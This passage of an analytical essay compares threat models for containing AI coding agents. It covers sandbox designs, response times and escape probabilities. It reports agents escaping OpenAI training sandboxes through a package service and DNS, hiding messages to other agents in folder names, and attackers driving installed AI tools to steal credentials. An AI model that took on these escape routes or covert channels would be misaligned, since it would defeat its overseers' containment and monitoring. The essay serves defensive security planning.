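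Shared weaknesses also help the defender, because a measure that stops one copy of an agent may stop them all. Decoys show some promise. In experiments from 2025, attackers driven by language models spent about 90% of their commands on fake resources that defenders planted. Newer models may be harder to fool, and agents that exchange notes can warn one another about a decoy. Whether shared weaknesses make containment easier depends on whether the defender or an attacker finds them first.

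### Punishment and redirection

The threat of prison may persuade a human intruder to choose a safer target or give up. An agent has no comparable stake in its future, so punishment cannot deter it directly, which makes it harder to contain. The law can still influence the people who build and deploy agents. Werner argues that an organisation that tests a model with fewer safeguards and fails to contain it remains accountable for both decisions. Accountability gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand, but it cannot stop an agent that is already running.

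Outsiders can also turn an agent against its deployer. Bribing or deceiving people usually takes time and a separate effort for each target, whereas text written for one agent can reach thousands of others. CrowdStrike found that in 2025 attackers put malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to make the tools generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

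In a case Mandiant investigated, a human intruder used an AI agent that the victim had already installed. A credential-stealing program called QUIETVAULT checked the victim's computer for an AI command-line tool, then gave the tool prepared prompts to help find access tokens for two software-sharing services.

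## How the comparison changes a threat model

A threat model has to name the party that might do harm. Published guidance on agents differs on whether that party is a careless colleague, a trusted program that an outsider has taken over, an insider who misuses authorised access, or an opponent that attacks the sandbox itself. Each assumption leads a deployer to choose different controls.

### From careless colleague to hostile operator

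The mildest assumption appears in everyday advice to programmers. *You better put your Agent in a Sandbox* (Merikan, 2026) compares giving an agent unrestricted use of the terminal to handing "a hyperactive junior developer" the user's full privileges, tools and logged-in sessions. In this comparison the main danger is a mistaken command, though Merikan also mentions prompt injection. He suggests asking the agent to list every credential it can find, without printing the values. The agent usually names only the best-known places, although it can reach practically everything on the computer, so a short list is weak evidence that its access is narrow.

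NVIDIA considers indirect prompt injection the primary threat to coding agents, which means treating the agent as a hijacked deputy. A deployer who agrees can concentrate on what the agent reads and where it can send data. Podala Narasimha identifies the dangerous cases with a test popularised by Willison. Serious harm usually requires one session to combine untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate externally or change something. Removing any one of the three sharply limits what a successful injection can do.

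The July 2026 agents show a gap in this test. They looked for an internet connection even though their sessions appeared to lack two of the three ingredients. No outsider had planted instructions for them, and OpenAI had meant them to have no internet access.

The insider in Podala Narasimha's threat model is a person who uses the agent to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. To prevent this, each request should carry the identities of both the agent and the user, and the system should allow only actions permitted to both. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes a similar gap in an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox would not have helped, because the agent was supposed to use that service.

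*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* comes closest to assuming a hostile operator. It makes no assumption about the model's goals, but treats the model as a potential attacker of the software that enforces the rules. This goes beyond the hijacked deputy because the deployer has to protect that software as well as the assets it guards.

The paper's case studies mostly support the milder assumption. They cover eleven attacks on agent products, all by outsiders. In all eleven, information flowed where it should not have, and at least six involved excessive privileges, but only two involved tampering with trusted parts of the system. The July intrusion is much stronger evidence for planning against the agent itself.

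Anthropic plans for careless or malicious users, misbehaving models and outside attackers together. It observes that less capable models make more obvious errors, while more capable ones are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by bypassing unwritten restrictions. Its own models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. If this trend continues, each new model will resemble a careless colleague less and an intruder more.

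### Anthropic's designs for three products

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was now routine. Training and filters had made failures less likely, but the blast radius (the most damage an agent could do with its access) had grown. The company limits the blast radius differently in each of its three main agent products.

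| Product | Where commands run | What the agent can damage | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Little beyond the session's own files | Nothing |
| Claude Code | The user's computer, inside an operating-system sandbox | The project folder | Shell commands that need approval |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user shares | Which folders to share |

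The claude.ai container lasts for only one session and cannot reach the user's files. This limits both the damage an agent can do and the work it can perform. Anthropic's main concern here is to protect its servers and isolate customers from one another, as hosting companies have long had to do.

Claude Code needs access to the user's files, so its design relies on programmers who can read a shell command. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. This happened because Claude Code read the project's settings at startup. Anthropic now delays reading them until the user consents, and advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

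Cowork is for office workers, who may not be able to judge a shell command, so Anthropic gave it a boundary that does not depend on their approval. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a single-session token that can be revoked separately. Users can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if an agent gained full control inside the virtual machine.

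Anthropic later moved parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. In the first version, the agent loop ran inside, so no outside component could grant the agent an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside, which it considers to have had minimal effect on security. It also moved out the local connectors, programs that link Claude to other software, because they were hard to audit inside and some needed to reach databases on the user's computer. The connectors now run like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which to allow.

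According to Anthropic, the established isolation software in all three products has been dependable, while a filter that the company wrote itself failed. A Trail of Bits post, quoted by Schneier on Security in September, concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough" for an agent skilled at hacking. These findings seem to conflict but are compatible, because Anthropic was describing products in ordinary use up to May, whereas Trail of Bits told a later model to escape and gave it hours to try. Anthropic's record is therefore more reassuring for a deployer whose agents only do office work than for one who runs hacking tests.

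### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

Before the July intrusion, OpenAI had designed its sandboxes to prevent uncontrolled outgoing traffic, visits to forbidden destinations and gaps in the record of a model's network activity. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. The package service was part of this protection, but OpenAI had planned much less for agents that would attack the service itself than for agents that might visit forbidden destinations.

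OpenAI's plan of August 2026 covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It includes network and access protections across the research environment, several layers of confinement, regular automated security tests, monitoring of models' written reasoning and a centralised response process. Its general lesson is that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be "robust and independent of one another".

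The events of 9 July show why it matters that containment layers are independent. According to OpenAI, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The second then tried to reach the internet, but the network controls, a separate layer, stopped it. The agent got out by attacking the package service, which had its own way past those controls.

Suppose two layers each fail against one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But if the same weakness defeats both layers, one in ten still gets through, because the second layer stops no attacks that the first one misses.

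In September, OpenAI had to stop another agent, which had reached the internet from a training sandbox and run for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* appears to describe the same episode. It reports that the agent communicated with an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI then paused work with tools on its most capable models.

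The September response was better than those in June and July. Staff stopped the agent in less than half the time it took on 19 July, and OpenAI paused similar work afterwards, which it had not done in June. But an agent had again got out through a basic service that networked computers normally need, and two and a half hours is still a long time given how fast agents work. Stan notes that American lawmakers were pushing for AI "kill switches" at the time. A switch would shorten the final step of a response, but it would not help staff notice the activity or decide that it was serious, which caused most of the delay in June.

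### What the intruder assumption adds

Treating an agent as an intruder rather than a careless colleague means seeing a shared package service as a possible way out and a place to meet other agents, not just a convenience. Docker, which sells container software, recommends in *17,600 Actions* controlling every place where an agent can leave something lasting, separating permission to read from permission to write, and comparing activity across runs. OpenAI's agents needed the package service only to download packages, but in May its shared login also let them store files, which they used as notes. After OpenAI removed the login from new work in early July, agents wrote messages in folder names instead. Anything that one agent can write and another can read may carry messages.

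Treating the agent as an intruder also changes what it means to approve a destination. Anthropic's advice to treat each permitted address as a granted ability came from an attack, but a permitted address can also give an agent unexpected abilities in ordinary work. Willison asked Claude Fable 5, running in the web version of Claude Code, to test a sandbox product. The agent's environment could not run the product, so it set up a temporary job on GitHub's computers, ran the tests there and planned to remove the job afterward. Willison was pleased with this "creative solution", but it showed that access to GitHub gave the agent access to a second computer with different limits. A threat model that described GitHub only as a place to store code would have omitted this access.

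Some sandboxes let an agent use a credential without seeing it. In one from the software company Deno, the agent sees only a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real key when a request goes to an approved address. Willison helped build sandboxes with a similar feature, released in November 2026. An agent cannot steal a key it never sees, but while running it can still do whatever the key allows, so the deployer also has to limit what the key allows. In Podala Narasimha's example, an agent may change the size of a running service but may not reduce it to zero. The cluster enforces this rule, so it applies even if the agent bypasses its usual gateway with a stolen credential.

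Fresh environments matter because an intruder's progress accumulates. Anthropic warns that hidden instructions stored in an agent's memory or working folder reload every time the agent starts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one such attack, in which text from an untrusted document entered ChatGPT's memory and the application then sent the user's later conversations to an outsider.

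How much a fresh environment helps depends on how many steps an escape takes. Suppose it takes two steps in order, and each command has a chance r of completing the current step. If the deployer replaces the environment after every n commands, the chance of an escape within one such period is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^n − n × r × (1 − r)^(n − 1)

The two subtracted terms are the chances that no command succeeds and that exactly one does. Over m periods, the total chance is 1 − (1 − P)^m. The figures below are illustrative and assume an agent that runs ten commands a minute for eight hours, with r = 0.001.

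| How often the environment is replaced | Chance of an escape in eight hours |
|---|---|
| Never | 95% |
| Every hour | 65% |
| Every ten minutes | 20% |

Replacing the environment doesn't help if an escape takes only one step, because the agent loses no progress. It also doesn't help if the agent can save its progress somewhere that survives the replacement. OpenAI's agents, whose runs were also short-lived, did this in July. A time limit on each run works the same way, so it should come with a check on what the agent can pass to the next run.

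Layers can also interfere with each other. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that, by his account, made the agent run a hostile program about 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent detected the program and tried to stop it, but the automatic reviewer that had allowed the program to start blocked the command to end it. Willison quotes Rehberger's conclusion that unattended agents need a sandbox, restricted egress and monitoring, and should not have access to the user's keys.

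A response usually has to be automatic to be faster than the agent, and Docker calls for containment "at machine speed". Automation only helps if the alarms can be trusted. Alderson argues in *ai safety vs security* that detection is not containment, and quotes Anthropic's admission that human reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives. If an alarm wrongly goes off once in 1,000 commands, an agent that runs ten commands a minute will be stopped needlessly about every 100 minutes. An automatic response should therefore start with steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing the agent and cutting its network access, and a person should decide whether to destroy the environment.

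### Whether sandboxing is enough

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) took up this question at the end of September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, where he presents himself mainly as a referee of other people's arguments. He is hard on OpenAI's security work, and points out that staff rebuilt the package server in July without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Taken alone, this suggests that OpenAI needed better sandboxes and more careful maintenance.

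Green also describes a danger that better sandboxes would not remove. During training runs, OpenAI's agents left notes in the package service that changed what other agents did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green imagines the same thing happening among personal assistants that belong to different people and communicate through email, chat and shared documents. That would have the ingredients of a worm, something that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. Green adds that OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on self-replicating hidden instructions, though nobody has yet seen this outside the laboratory.

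If Green is right, a deployer cannot solve the problem by strengthening the sandbox around each agent, because the instructions would travel through channels the agents need for their work, even if every sandbox worked as designed. But the July agents were unusually receptive to such messages. They had similar tasks and an interest in the same scorer, and most used a model that OpenAI had trained to work with other agents. Assistants with different owners, models and tasks might ignore most of these messages. The worm is a plausible threat that a deployer should plan for, although the July agents' behavior did not show that it would spread between agents with different owners.

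Several security specialists see less novelty in the escape. In a July remark collected by Willison, Thomas Ptacek argued that an open-weight model from 2025 could have done the same with a suitable harness, and that the escape surprised only people who assumed OpenAI had sound sandboxes. His point about the sandboxes is harder to dismiss than his claim about the older model, which probably goes too far, since the agents found several previously unknown flaws and escaped again after a repair.

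Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is people's inability to tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Willison had complained in May that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Both descriptions fit what happened in July. OpenAI's agents worked in isolated containers behind network controls, and a buyer comparing feature lists might have rated that setup highly. But the shared service mattered more than either feature, and a buyer would have learned about it only by asking what else the sandbox could reach.

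In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a position between the security specialists and people who see the incidents mainly as alignment failures. They agree with the security specialists that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think thirty-year-old security practice is enough for agents, because control methods will have to improve as agents do. They want more research on control, usable tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that staff adopt those tools. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

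Kapoor and Narayanan favour spending additional money on control over alignment. The opposing argument is that agents may learn to hide their reasoning, which would weaken the monitoring that much of control depends on. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces, which leaves time to act. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the public knows only about the agents that someone caught.

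They also concede that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. A well-built sandbox may be sufficient against today's agents, but a deployer has to plan for the sandbox it actually has. OpenAI has far more security staff than most companies that deploy agents, and it still connected its sandboxes to a shared service with a shared login.

The sceptics have no ready answer to Green's worm. Stopping it would require tracking where each piece of text came from and limiting what an agent may do after reading it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends this but acknowledges that it is difficult because a language model mixes all its inputs together. For now, a deployer can more easily limit which agents may write to places that other agents read.

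### What isolation costs

Stronger isolation usually makes an agent slower or less useful. Podala Narasimha recommends isolation software that sits between a container and the host's kernel, but notes that it slows programs that make many requests to the operating system. Fresh environments take time to start, so a deployer who wants one for every session may have to keep some ready in advance.

Isolation also hides the agent from the people defending the network, as companies considering Cowork found. Keeping the agent loop outside the sandbox and sending in only the code to be run restores some visibility. The harness can then record each command as the agent requests it, but it cannot monitor what a program does inside the sandbox after it starts. In Willison's version, the network proxy also shows its recent activity. The loop itself then needs protection, because it has more access than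 the code it sends in.

### One coding agent, three threat models

Suppose a software company uses an agent to fix bugs in its main product. The agent reads bug reports from the public, downloads packages, runs tests and proposes changes for a developer to review. It runs ten commands a minute. The company wants to protect its source code, its customers' data, its access keys and the running product. These assets are the same whatever the company assumes about the agent, but most of the other entries in its threat model depend on that assumption.

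| Entry | Error-prone employee | Hijacked deputy | Remote intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A misunderstanding or a wrong command | An outsider's text in a bug report or package | The agent's own search for a way to finish its task |
| Expected attempts | One | A few, until some text works | Hundreds an hour while the agent runs |
| Credentials | The developer's, except those for the running product | Only those the task needs | None inside the environment |
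| Network | Open | A list of permitted addresses | A list of permitted functions at each address |
| Package service | Not mentioned | A source of hostile text | Also a way out and a meeting place |
| Environment | Kept between tasks | Kept, with checks on stored instructions | Replaced after each task |
| Monitoring | A developer reads the proposed change | Checks on incoming text and outgoing data | Also a record of actions that the agent cannot alter |
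| Response | The next working day | Within hours | Within minutes, starting automatically |
| Recovery | Restore from backup | Replace exposed keys | Rebuild everything the agent could write to |

If the company treats the agent as a deputy instead of an employee, the threat model changes mainly in its entries about text and data. The company starts to consider who wrote a bug report and stops giving the agent keys it does not need. Treating the agent as an intruder then changes the entries about time and surroundings. The company has to consider the package service a target and anything left over from one task a danger to the next. It also has to measure its response time by the number of commands the agent can run before the company acts.

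To see how much the response entry matters, suppose each command has a 0.0001 chance of crossing the boundary and nothing stops the agent during the response delay. The formula for repeated attempts then gives the chance that the agent gets out.

| Who is working | Response delay | Commands before the stop | Chance of getting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, one command a minute | 1 hour | 60 | 0.6% |
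| The agent | 5 minutes | 50 | 0.5% |
| The agent | 1 hour | 600 | 5.8% |
| The agent | 2.5 hours | 1,500 | 13.9% |
| Ten copies of the agent | 1 hour | 6,000 | 45% |

The value of 0.0001 is invented, but it barely affects the comparison between the rows as long as the chances stay small. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person has roughly ten times the chance of getting out before the company responds. If the company accepted a one-hour response time for a human intruder, it needs to respond within six minutes for the agent and 36 seconds for ten copies to keep the risk the same. No team of people can guarantee a response in 36 seconds, so the company has to automate the first response or run fewer copies.

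The calculation assumes that the agent spends the whole delay trying to cross the boundary, with an equal chance of success on every command. A coding agent mostly edits files and runs tests, and few of its commands come near the boundary, so the table is better for choosing a response time than for predicting how often the company will have an incident.

### Where the intruder model asks for too much

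Some deployments don't need most of the intruder column. If the company moves the agent to a temporary container that holds one public project and no keys, and that can reach only a read-only package server, a successful attack gains little. Keeping a security team on call at night for that container would waste money. The claude.ai design follows the same reasoning. Its blast radius is small, so the agent can run commands without asking for approval.

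Treating an agent as an intruder can also block the work the rules are meant to protect. Our imaginary company may need to test its product against a payment service, which requires a key and a connection. If the rules forbid both, a developer will either run those tests by hand or quietly give the agent a way around the rules. Podala Narasimha proposes giving an agent more or less freedom depending on where it works and how risky each action is. The company could apply the strict rules when the agent tests payments and relax them when it corrects the documentation.

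### Accidents the intruder model misses

The measures in the intruder column do little to prevent accidents when the agent is using access it needs for its job. For example, if a developer asks the agent to tidy the test database, it could delete records that a colleague still needs even with all of those measures in place.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy matches what the user wanted. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions once, but an agent's task changes with every request, and its permissions should change too. Turning a request such as "tidy the test database" into exact rules is an unsolved research problem.

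The controls that help most with such accidents do not assume an opponent. Cowork's option to share a folder without allowing deletion would have saved the records. Podala Narasimha recommends that agents make lasting changes through proposals that a person can review and reverse. A company that adopted every control in the intruder column would still need the backups and the developer's review from the employee column, because rebuilding a server does not restore a colleague's records.
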